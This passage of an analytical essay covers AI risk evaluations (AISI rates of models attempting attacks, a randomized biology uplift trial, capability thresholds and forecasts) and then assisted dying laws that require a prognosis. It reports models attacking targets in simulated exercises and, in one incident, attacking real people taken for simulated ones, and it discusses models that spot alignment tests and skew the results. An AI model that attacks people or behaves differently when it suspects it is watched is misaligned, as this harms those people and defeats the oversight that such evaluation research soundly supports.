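| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful | 89% |
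| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles it had met or expected as its reasons for stopping, so its score may reflect those obstacles more than its restraint. Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before it finished, and its 8% might have been higher in a longer test. Weak elicitation may therefore affect measurements of a model's conduct as well as its skill.

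The low scores of the newer Anthropic models may be a success for alignment training, but these models also suspected far more often that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Suppose a model attacks half the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. Testers will measure an attack rate of 49% if it is suspicious in 2% of runs and 1% if it is suspicious in 98%, even though its behavior toward real targets is the same. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

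A model that believes its surroundings are fake may also behave worse than it would in reality, which could partly explain Astra's 32%. AISI still recommends that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The July incident is a good reason to do so, because Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated and attacked them.

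More realistic tests should help. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described a test setup that none of the models tried could reliably distinguish from real use. But most of the models in the table did not exist then, and newer models may be able to tell the difference.

### What people can do with a model

Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability would not establish how much the model helps someone who means harm. The best public evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone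 then worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The five tasks together modeled the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

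The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which involved cells, DNA and a virus. Hong and colleagues had made assumptions about this number when they planned the size of the trial. A separate survey had asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) to predict the result.

| Completed all three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
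|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group to succeed, and 4 did. Chance could not plausibly explain that miss, since 4 successes out of 77 fit a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%, well below the forecast. Their forecast for the internet group was also too high, but by an amount that chance could explain. The error went the other way on one task, keeping cells alive, which was much easier for novices than the planners had expected, even without AI.

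The trial does not show that the AI models were useless. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a large hindrance and a large benefit. The interval also includes the 2.25-fold increase that the forecasters had expected. The trial had little power to detect an effect because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time.

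Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

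The trial used models that are now old. Participants started with those available in June 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available during the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. None of the models had classifiers to block dangerous answers, so the trial did not measure the effect of those safeguards.

Anthropic had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, as a precaution, five weeks before the trial began. The trial does not show that this was a false alarm, because its interval is so wide that the model might still more than double a novice's chances.

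### Why written tests give a different answer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on written questions and computer-based biology tasks. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval lies well above 1, unlike any in the pooled laboratory results. The only tasks on which the two groups did about equally well were a set of long-form virology questions.

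The two studies used different people, tasks and models, so the gap between their results has more than one possible cause. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, written by experts in technical language, may exaggerate how much a novice would benefit. A beginner may spend a week following a bad answer that would prompt an expert to ask a better question. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

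Participants may not have gotten the most out of the models, which could also explain some of the gap. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyze. A practiced user might have learned much more from the same models. But participants who used AI more heavily did no better at keeping cells alive.

Participants' own forecasts were also inaccurate. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The group without AI ended up with the higher opinion of it.

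The trial was easier than a real attack would be in some respects and harder in others. Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some of the steps. But a real attacker could have more than eight weeks, some relevant training and a partner, none of which the trial allowed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

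### Neither low nor high

When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in 2023, it hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed a capability threshold, and that this could persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it conceded that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to make a strong case that it was high.

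A quick test for dangerous capabilities becomes less informative as models improve, because more harmless models pass it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If 95% of dangerous models pass the test but only 10% of harmless ones do, a pass raises that probability to about 70%. Once 90% of harmless models pass, a pass raises it from 20% to only about 21%.

A harder, more realistic test would help, so Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the work was finished. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the laboratory work took 57 days, and the results appeared almost six months after it ended. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 69 days later. If it had begun the same laboratory work with Mythos 5.1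 on September 1, it would have had 12 days for everything else, including recruiting participants, before Mythos 5.2 came out.

A late trial is still somewhat useful. If it shows that an older model clearly helped novices, the model's successor probably does too. But a finding that the older model didn't help is only weak evidence about a better one. Late trials therefore support having safeguards more strongly than they support removing them.

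While the evidence remains ambiguous, the default determines what is done. Anthropic has applied the safeguards it would need if the risk were high, which is reasonable while they burden it so little. But this caution did not bring about the wider action Anthropic wanted because, as the company admits, its own uncertainty is a weak argument for asking a whole industry to act.

### What the next model will do

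Forecasts about the next model matter because companies need months to prepare safeguards, and because the score that should trigger a warning depends on how fast an ability grows. Several such forecasts can now be checked against what happened, but they are too few and too different to give an error rate.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyberattack ability of AI models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to the news site gentic.news. The site attributes the change to Claude Mythos Preview, but that model came out later, so the revision must have had another cause. A company that tested every six months and planned for the slower rate would have left room for growth of about 70% between tests. At the faster rate, the ability would have grown by about 140%, and the model could have passed the danger level before the next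 test.

Mythos Preview then improved while keeping the same name. A month after its launch, AISI tested a newer version that completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An approval of "Mythos Preview" based on the launch version would also have covered the newer version, even though it could complete a simulation that the launch version had not.

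OpenAI also misjudged its timing, since Astra reached the Critical level before the company had revised its framework as planned. Either the models improved faster than OpenAI expected or the revision took longer.

In these three cases AI systems became capable sooner than people had planned for, but the experts who forecast the laboratory trial expected AI to help far more than it did. Both errors can occur together, because models can improve at computer-based tasks faster than forecasters expect while the benefit to a beginner at a laboratory bench lags behind. No single correction, such as always assuming that forecasts are too low, would therefore have improved all of these forecasts.

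A model's conduct is even harder to extrapolate than its skill. In AISI's simulated exercises, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 8% of runs for Opus 4.8 to 60% for the more capable Mythos 5. It then fell to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, although extrapolating from the previous two models would have predicted a further rise. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. A trend in conduct can reverse in a single release because training choices and models' recognition of tests can both change between versions.

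### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the problem of sudden jumps

Anthropic had to make all three forecasts again in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to one model, and the Fable version has the stronger safeguards and is open to everyone. Anthropic already treated the previous version as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The open question was whether the new model reached a higher threshold, CB-2, for models that could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September, Anthropic had judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and it now reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

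The evidence came largely from an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. In the virus project, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analyzing data, but it often overestimated how new an idea was and misjudged which technical details mattered.

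The estimate of time saved had nearly doubled, while the quality of the plans remained poor. Which of these should decide the matter depends on what the threshold means, and Anthropic had not published a score that would count as crossing it. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows these documents closely, asked for such a score. The wording of the threshold had also changed in August. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it might help. If the definition changes between models, it is harder to check later whether the earlier judgments were right.

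There is little automated testing to use as a backup. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic relied heavily on exercises with human participants. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Human exercises are more realistic, but they are slow and so small that a few unusually good or bad teams can change the result.

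Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the threshold. In the same review he rejected Anthropic's finding on automated AI research, so he was not simply deferring to the company. He argued that each new model is a little better than the last and falls short for familiar reasons, but that at some point somebody will find a way around those reasons. He was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

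A calculation shows why he may be right. Suppose a project fails if any of its five steps fails. A model succeeds 90% of the time at each of four steps, but only 5% of the time at the fifth, which requires good judgment. It completes the whole project about 3% of the time. If a new model, or a user with a clever technique, raises the fifth step's success rate to 90%, the project's success rate rises to 59%. The average across the steps rises only from 73% to 90%, which looks like ordinary progress. Under these assumptions, years of improvement at the first four steps barely change the project's success rate until the fifth step improves too.

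The calculation assumes that one weakness holds the whole project back, but real projects may have several, which would make progress more gradual. Nobody knows which is true of new biological weapons. Testers could learn more by supplying the missing judgment, for example by having an expert correct the model's choices at its weakest step, and measuring how far the project gets. A model that failed even with that help would be further from the threshold than one that needed the help to succeed.

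## Assisted dying laws that require a prognosis

Researchers have compared doctors' forecasts of survival with how long tens of thousands of patients actually lived. But few asked doctors to make the forecast that an assisted dying law requires, and these laws can be read in several ways.

### How a request becomes a prescription

A patient in Oregon must make two oral requests and one written request. The 15-day wait separates the two oral requests, and at least 48 hours must normally pass between the written request and the prescription. Two people must witness the written request. At least one of them must have no family tie to the patient, no claim on the estate and no job at the facility providing the care.

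The attending doctor gives the prognosis and explains alternatives such as hospice care and pain control. The second doctor must confirm the diagnosis and verify that the patient is capable, informed and acting voluntarily. If either doctor suspects that a mental disorder is impairing the patient's judgment, a psychiatrist or psychologist must rule that out before anyone writes a prescription. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) reports that only two of the patients who qualified in 2025 had been referred for this evaluation.

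Oregon's statute, which the Oregon Health Authority publishes, makes it much easier to withdraw a request for assisted dying than to make one. A patient needs mental capacity to go ahead, but can cancel at any time and in any manner, whatever their mental state, and the doctor must offer the chance to cancel before prescribing. This asymmetry prevents some mistaken permissions with little downside, since a patient who cancels can usually ask again.

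The patient makes the final decision about whether and when to take the drug. Oregon doctors wrote prescriptions for 637 people in 2025. By late January 2026, the state knew that 358 of them had died from taking the drug and that 100 had died of other causes without taking it. It did not yet know whether the other 179 had taken it. The Act does not require a new prognosis before the patient takes the drug, even if months have passed. Of the 400 people who died from the drug in 2025, 42 had received their prescriptions in an earlier year.

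Doctors skipped the waiting periods for 193 patients, or 30% of those who got prescriptions. That exemption depends on a second forecast, over days instead of months, and doctors are much more accurate over the shorter period.

### Time limits in Australia and Britain

All six Australian states have assisted dying laws with time limits, but the limits and the wording differ.

| Place | Limit | How the law describes the forecast |
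|---|---|---|
| Victoria (Act of 2017, as passed), South Australia, Tasmania | 6 months, or 12 for neurodegenerative disease | The illness is "expected" to cause death |
| Western Australia, New South Wales | 6 months, or 12 for neurodegenerative disease | The illness will cause death "on the balance of probabilities" |
| Queensland | 12 months for everyone | The illness is "expected" to cause death |

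Neurodegenerative diseases, such as motor neurone disease, gradually destroy nerve cells. A patient may lose the ability to swallow or communicate long before the last six months, so a six-month rule could force them to wait until they can no longer ask. The 12-month limit avoids some of those mistaken refusals, but a patient may give up as much as a year of life even when the forecast is right. The Irish Times' *Assisted dying close to becoming law in Jersey* (2026) reports that Jersey, a British crown dependency, chose the same six- and 12-month limits in legislation that was close to becoming law in July.

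As of December 2026, neither England and Wales nor Scotland has such a law. The House of Commons twice backed a bill for England and Wales with a six-month prognosis limit, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords, where opponents drew out the debate. Supporters brought back an almost identical bill, which the Commons rejected on September 11 by 286 votes to 270 (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England*, 2026). The new bill would have required approval from two doctors and an expert panel. Prognosis was only one of the objections. In *Comment*, an account of the defeat, health law professor Mullock (2026) also points to unanswered questions about who would provide the service and where. Thirty-seven Labour members who had voted for the earlier bill in June 2025 did not vote for the new one.

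The Scottish bill originally required a patient to have an advanced, progressive illness that doctors reasonably expected to cause premature death, but it set no time limit. STV News' *MSPs reject bid to limit assisted dying to those with six months* describes an early attempt to add one, whose sponsor wanted "absolute clarity" that death was weeks or months away. Another member proposed a three-month limit but withdrew it. SPICe Spotlight's *An update on how the Scottish and UK assisted dying bills compare* (2025) still listed the missing limit among the main differences between the Scottish and UK bills. The Scottish Parliament added a six-month limit at the last stage, in March 2026 (Robson's *Assisted Dying for Terminally Ill Adults (Scotland) Bill* (2026)), but voted down the whole bill days later, by 69 to 57 (Scottish Government's *Assisted Dying for Terminally Ill Adults (Scotland)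 Bill* (2026)).

### What "expected to die within six months" means

A doctor can at best estimate a patient's survival from how long similar patients live, and some of them live much longer than others. "Expected to die within six months" could mean that half of such patients die by then, or that nearly all of them do.

The difference is large. Suppose, for simplicity, that a patient's risk of dying is the same every month.

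| Reading of the six-month limit | Median survival | Share who die within six months | Share alive after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median is six months | 6 months | 50% | 25% |
| The average is six months | 4.2 months | 63% | 14% |
| The best case is six months (only one in ten lives longer) | 1.8 months | 90% | 1% |

Under the first reading, half of the patients who only just qualify would outlive the limit, even if every doctor forecast perfectly. Under the last reading, a doctor would have to turn away a patient with a median survival of three months, even though that patient has a 75% chance of dying within the limit.

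Australian doctors and lawyers have argued about how to read the six-month prognosis requirement in Victoria's Act. In 2022 three cancer specialists, Nahm, Stockler and Kiely, suggested that the law might cover only people with an expected survival of about two months, which is close to requiring that death come within six months even in the best case. Ryan, White and Stewart (2023), in *Voluntary assisted dying*, replied that the Act mentions neither a percentage nor a best case, and that a doctor only has to expect, on clinical grounds, that the illness will cause death within six months. They feared that the stricter reading would exclude patients whom Parliament had meant to include.

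Ryan and colleagues are right about the text, but neither their reading nor Oregon's Act settles how sure a doctor must be of the prognosis. Western Australia and New South Wales set the standard at the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not.

The probability a doctor requires also implies how bad they consider each error. By the cost rule, a doctor who approves requests above 50% treats a mistaken permission and a mistaken refusal as equally bad, while one who requires 90% treats a mistaken permission as nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Legislators who require only that death be "expected" leave each doctor to choose the probability.

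Doctors can give probabilities when asked. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists to estimate, for each of 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer, how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. The estimates were well calibrated: 10% of the patients died sooner than the worst-case estimate, which was the time 90% were expected to outlive. But the median patient lived 12 months, so most of these people were not close to death, and the study covered only cancer.

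The laws also leave open what treatment the forecast should assume. Someone with kidney failure may live for years on dialysis but only weeks without it. Oregon's Act doesn't specify whether the doctor should assume that the patient accepts every treatment offered. A patient who refuses dialysis can turn a long prognosis into a short one that is quite accurate, but people still disagree about whether the law should cover such a patient.

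### What the studies of prognosis tested

Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont published the best-known study of prognosis in 2000. Whenever a participating hospice admitted a patient, they asked the referring doctor how long the patient would live, as *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network* describes. A forecast counted as correct if it was within 33% of the actual survival time, so for a patient who lived 24 days, any answer from 16 to 32 days was correct. Only 20% of the forecasts were correct, and doctors usually overestimated survival.

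Critics of assisted dying often cite that 20%, but it doesn't measure how often doctors correctly predict death within six months. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports that the median of Christakis and Lamont's 468 forecasts was 77 days and median survival was 24 days, both far below six months. A doctor who predicted 77 days for a patient who died on day 24 was wrong by the study's test but would have been right under Oregon's law. The study also provides little evidence about how often doctors would mistakenly approve patients who would live longer than six months, because American hospices mostly admit people whom doctors have already certified as likely to die within that time. At least three quarters of the study's patients died within 58 days.

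The direction of the error matters for the law because, under a six-month rule, overestimating survival leads doctors to refuse some patients who qualify. The same review covered 17 studies in which doctors predicted how long patients would live, and in most of the comparisons the forecasts were too long. In one study from 2014, the median forecast was 219 days and the median survival was 126. More than half of the patients died within six months, but doctors had predicted that more than half would live longer.

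Doctors' predictions are more reliable when death is very close, but they also miss many such deaths. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* followed 1,833 people with incurable cancer in Britain. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths within a week. When doctors and nurses agreed on a joint forecast of "days", "weeks" or "months or more", they were right for 61.9% of patients. The last group includes both people who will die in three months and people who will live for three years, so the figure does not measure how well anyone would apply a six-month limit.

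The largest study, *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* (Orlovic, Droney and colleagues, 2023), used 98,187 records from a London system that shares patients' wishes about their care with ambulance crews and other staff. Clinicians had chosen a likely prognosis from a list of categories that had no exact boundaries, so the researchers defined "days" as under 14 days, "weeks" as 14 to 59 days, "months" as 60 to 364 days, and "years" as anything longer.

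| Forecast | Number of patients | Died sooner | Correct | Lived longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 3,260 | not possible | 74% | 26% |
| Weeks | 12,457 | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| Months | 27,123 | 30% | 32% | 37% |
| Years | 55,347 | 17% | 83% | not possible |

The overall accuracy was 62%, mostly because many patients were expected to live for years and did. An assisted dying law depends on the forecasts in the middle of the table, and fewer than a third of those were right. The high accuracy of "days" forecasts supports Oregon's exemption from the waiting periods more than it supports the six-month limit.

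Still, some errors in the table would not have led to a wrong legal decision. A patient expected to live "months" who died after three weeks was put in the wrong category, but would have been correctly approved. The worrying cases are patients who lived much longer than expected. A year later, 14% of those expected to live only weeks were still alive, as were 37% of those expected to live months.

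### Cancer, organ failure and dementia

The London data can be used to test a 12-month limit like Queensland's, but not to test a six-month limit exactly, because the "months" category runs from two months to 12. A forecast of days, weeks or months counts as a prediction of death within a year, and a forecast of "years" counts as a prediction of survival beyond it. Regrouping the figures by disease shows how many patients outlived a prediction of death within a year and how many died within a year despite a forecast of "years".

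| Main disease | Expected to die within a year, but lived longer (mistaken permission) | Expected to live longer, but died within a year (mistaken refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16% | 32% |
| Respiratory disease | 36% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 38% | 14% |
| Dementia and frailty | 42% | 21% |
| All patients | 28% | 17% |

Among patients whom doctors expected to die within a year, about one in six with cancer and more than four in ten with dementia lived longer. A single rule for every disease would therefore lead to more mistaken refusals for cancer patients and more mistaken permissions for people with dementia or organ failure.

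This is because the diseases progress differently. With many cancers, people stay fairly well until a steep decline that doctors can recognize. People with heart or lung failure have repeated crises, any of which may kill them, but they often recover and live for years. People with dementia or frailty decline slowly, with no clear last stage. Someone with advanced dementia would also usually lack the capacity to ask for an assisted death, so the dementia figures matter less for these laws than the figures for heart and lung disease.

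In the paper, half of the cancer patients forecast to live "months" died within 83 days and three quarters within 239, so between half and three quarters died within six months. Among patients with heart or lung disease who got the same forecast, the share was between a quarter and a half. A doctor who approved everyone with that forecast would therefore have been right about most of the cancer patients but wrong about most of those with heart or lung disease.

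These are rough estimates. Some records were only a few months old when the researchers extracted the data in April 2021, so nobody could know whether those patients would survive a year. The clinicians were planning care, and might have been more careful if they had been deciding whether to prescribe a lethal drug. The patients had not asked to die, and people who do may be sicker than average. Oregon's records can't resolve these uncertainties, because they can't show how long patients who took the drug would otherwise have lived.

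The mix of diseases is shifting toward ones that make prognosis harder. Cancer accounted for 71% of assisted deaths in Oregon from 1998 to 2023, but 61% in 2025. The share involving heart or circulatory disease rose from 7% to 11%, and the share involving neurological disease rose from 11% to 14%.

### Is a six-month limit a safeguard?

Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and member of Parliament, told the Commons during the September debate that when he forecasts whether someone has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right." Scott Murray, a retired professor of palliative care in Edinburgh, argues in a statement published by the Usher Institute (2025) that no test or examination lets a clinician reliably and safely declare that a patient will die within six months. He and Simon Etkind made this case in a medical journal while both British bills were under discussion.

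*Experts are divided over six-month safeguard for assisted dying* is a debate between Katherine Sleeman, a professor of palliative care at King's College London, and Sam Ahmedzai, a retired colleague. Sleeman describes predictions of death within six or 12 months as "toss-a-coin territory" because doctors who made them were right only 46% of the time, in about 6,500 forecasts.

She doesn't name a study, but her figure matches one in a 2017 review of the "surprise question" by Nicola White and colleagues at University College London. Clinicians ask themselves whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a given period, often a year, and a "no" counts as a prediction of death. About 54% of the predicted deaths did not occur within the period.

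The surprise question was designed to find patients who might benefit from early palliative care, not to apply a law like Oregon's. A false alarm does little harm in palliative care. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of dying this year would not be surprised by the death but would not expect it either. Many of the 54% may therefore have been reasonable answers to the question rather than failed forecasts.

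The comparison with a coin is also wrong because it ignores the base rate. If 20% of the patients in these studies died within the period, picking patients at random would be right 20% of the time, so being right 46% of the time is more than twice as good as chance. If the test worked equally well in a group where 60% would die within the period, about 84% of the deaths it predicted would occur. People who ask for an assisted death are probably closer to the second group, although nobody has measured their base rate directly.

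Sleeman has other objections that better forecasting would not resolve. She considers six months arbitrary, since four or eight would do as well, and thinks the rule discriminates against people who will live longer and so suffer longer. The rule also implies that people near death need less protection than others, which she says is not true of the patients she sees. She suspects that the limit exists to win votes. In surveys by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 70% of people supported a six-month limit and 64% supported a 12-month limit.

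Ahmedzai replies that prognosis already guides decisions about which drugs patients can get and when they should move to palliative care. He argues that patients want a guide and do not expect a date. He adds that cancer is the most common disease in assisted dying and has the best survival data, and that shorter estimates are more reliable. A stricter limit might make patients eligible too late to arrange a peaceful death.

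The London study supports much of this, at least for cancer, but it only partly supports the claim about shorter estimates. Forecasts of "weeks" were in the right category no more often than forecasts of "months", though patients forecast to live "weeks" were much less likely to survive more than a year. The argument from existing practice is weaker. A patient referred to palliative care too early gets extra help and can leave the service later, so a forecast can be accurate enough for that referral without being accurate enough for an assisted death.

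The strongest defense rests on the patient's repeated request. Ahmedzai points out that nobody has to take the drug, so a patient who turns out to be stable can leave it unused. He also wants doctors to review the prognosis every two to three months if a patient lives longer than expected. This protects patients who notice the error in time, but half of the people who died under Oregon's law in 2025 did so within 24 days of their first request, which leaves little time to discover that a six-month forecast was wrong. A patient may also be asking because of the forecast, and repeating the request shows that the wish is steady but doesn't correct the forecast.

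Ahmedzai also expects the two doctors to reach their prognoses independently and to explain their reasoning. If each doctor would wrongly approve 20% of ineligible patients, both would approve only 4% if their errors were unrelated, but the full 20% if the second followed the first. According to Robson, the Scottish Parliament rejected an amendment that would have barred anyone from acting as the second doctor after discussing the case with the first or seeing the first doctor's notes. Requiring a second independent opinion also means that more eligible patients are refused. If each doctor wrongly refuses 20% of eligible patients and their errors are unrelated, 36% will meet at least one refusal.

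### Canada: from a gate to a sorting rule

Canada's 2016 assisted dying law required that the patient's natural death be "reasonably foreseeable". The patient also had to be in an advanced state of irreversible decline and suffering intolerably. Canada never set a limit in months, and the 2016 law stated that nobody had to predict how much time was left.

Canada's requirement that death be "reasonably foreseeable" avoided false precision but made the threshold much harder to locate, because everyone's death is foreseeable in some sense. In 2017 an Ontario court considered a woman in her late seventies with severe osteoarthritis, which is painful but not normally fatal. It held that her age and overall condition could make her death reasonably foreseeable even without a terminal disease. Two doctors applying a six-month rule may disagree about how long a patient will live, but under the Canadian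 rule they could agree about that and still disagree about whether death was soon enough. The characteristic error is inconsistency, in which a patient's eligibility depends on which doctor they see.

Jean Truchon and Nicole Gladu, both from Quebec, challenged the requirement itself. Truchon had cerebral palsy and had lost the use of all his limbs, and Gladu lived with the late effects of polio. Both met the other conditions, but neither was near death. In September 2019 Justice Christine Baudouin of the Superior Court of Quebec ruled in *Truchon* that the requirement violated their constitutional rights to life, liberty, security and equality. The federal government did not appeal.

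In March 2021 Canada's Parliament replaced the single track for assisted dying with two. The first, for patients whose death is reasonably foreseeable, has no minimum waiting period. The second, for all other patients, requires an assessment of at least 90 days, unless the patient is about to lose the capacity to consent. On this second track, one of the assessors must have expertise in the condition or consult somebody who does. The patient must also hear about and seriously consider other ways to relieve the suffering, such as counseling and disability support.

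In Canada, the forecast now determines which safeguards apply, so a wrong forecast does less harm than it would in Oregon. A patient wrongly placed on the second track waits up to three months longer, and one wrongly placed on the first loses the extra checks, but neither is excluded because of the forecast alone. Health Canada counted 15,343 assisted deaths in 2023, of which 622 were on the second track.

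A mistaken permission in Oregon may shorten a patient's life by months or years, whereas one on Canada's second track, which accounted for those 622 deaths, could shorten it by decades. The relevant forecast there is whether the suffering can be relieved by means the patient would accept, and it may be wrong because good care exists but the patient can't get it. In March 2025 the United Nations committee on disability rights urged Canada to repeal the second track. Supporters of the track answer, as Baudouin did, that forcing a competent adult to endure decades of intolerable suffering is also a grave harm.

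### The Dutch test of suffering

Dutch law, in force since 2002, does not require that the patient be expected to die within a set time. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. Doctor and patient must agree that there is no reasonable alternative. A second, independent doctor must see the patient and give a written opinion.

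A patient can therefore qualify in one country and fail in another.

| Patient | Oregon | Canada | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, three weeks to live, little suffering | Eligible | Probably not eligible | Not eligible |
| Motor neurone disease, about two years to live, unbearable suffering | Not eligible | Probably eligible on the first track | Eligible if there is no reasonable alternative |
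| Severe chronic pain, decades to live | Not eligible | Possibly eligible on the second track | Possibly eligible |

Oregon's Act does not require patients to be suffering, although they often mention it. Of those who died under the Act in 2025, 89% had told their doctors they were concerned about losing autonomy, and 37% had mentioned pain or the fear of it. The Dutch test of unbearable suffering is closer to what such patients care about, but it is harder for anyone else to verify because it depends on the patient's own experience. A doctor may therefore approve someone whose distress would have passed, or turn away a stoical patient who describes severe suffering too calmly.

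"No prospect of improvement" is also a forecast, and sometimes it is harder to make than a forecast of survival. Doctors can usually be confident about it when a patient has widespread cancer. But a patient with severe depression might respond to the next treatment after several have failed, and no examination can rule that out in advance. Wrongly approving such a patient's request ends a life that might have become bearable, while wrongly refusing it may leave the patient to suffer for many years.

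## What rewards and penalties do to a doctor's prognosis

Most of the doctors in the survival studies had little to gain or lose from their forecasts. Oregon's doctors also have little at stake, because the Act protects anyone who follows it in good faith. But under some laws, such as American abortion bans with an exception for threats to the patient's life, a doctor can go to prison for one kind of error. Other laws pay the doctor's employer for the opposite kind, as when Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays for hospice care. In both cases, the doctor has a reason to apply a different threshold from the one in the law.

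### The doctor's own costs

The cost rule permits an action if p, the probability that its condition is not met, is below R ÷ (R + P). A doctor with something personal at stake will add it to the calculation. If a mistaken permission costs the doctor K and a mistaken refusal costs the doctor k, the rule becomes:

permit only if p < (R + k) ÷ (R + k + P + K)

Suppose either error causes a loss of 10 for everyone else, and the doctor regards a criminal conviction as a loss of 10,000. If one mistaken permission in 20 leads to a conviction, the doctor's expected loss from conviction for each mistaken permission, K, is 500.

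| The doctor's own stake | Permit only if p is below | How sure the doctor must be that the condition is met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 5% chance of conviction after a mistaken permission | 1.9% | 98% |
| 0.5% chance of conviction | 14% | 86% |
| 0.5% chance of conviction, and a loss of 40 for a mistaken refusal | 45% | 55% |
| No penalties, and a payment of 8 for every permission | 90% | 10% |

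In the last row, the payment reduces the loss from a mistaken permission to 2 and raises the loss from a mistaken refusal to 18. The doctor in this table counts other people's losses in full, but prison is so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs those losses.

The table also assumes that a doctor who is right will not be prosecuted. If a prosecutor might charge that doctor anyway, the expected harm to the doctor counts against acting. Once that expected harm exceeds 10, this doctor would refuse even when certain that the law allows the action.

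### The Texas exception

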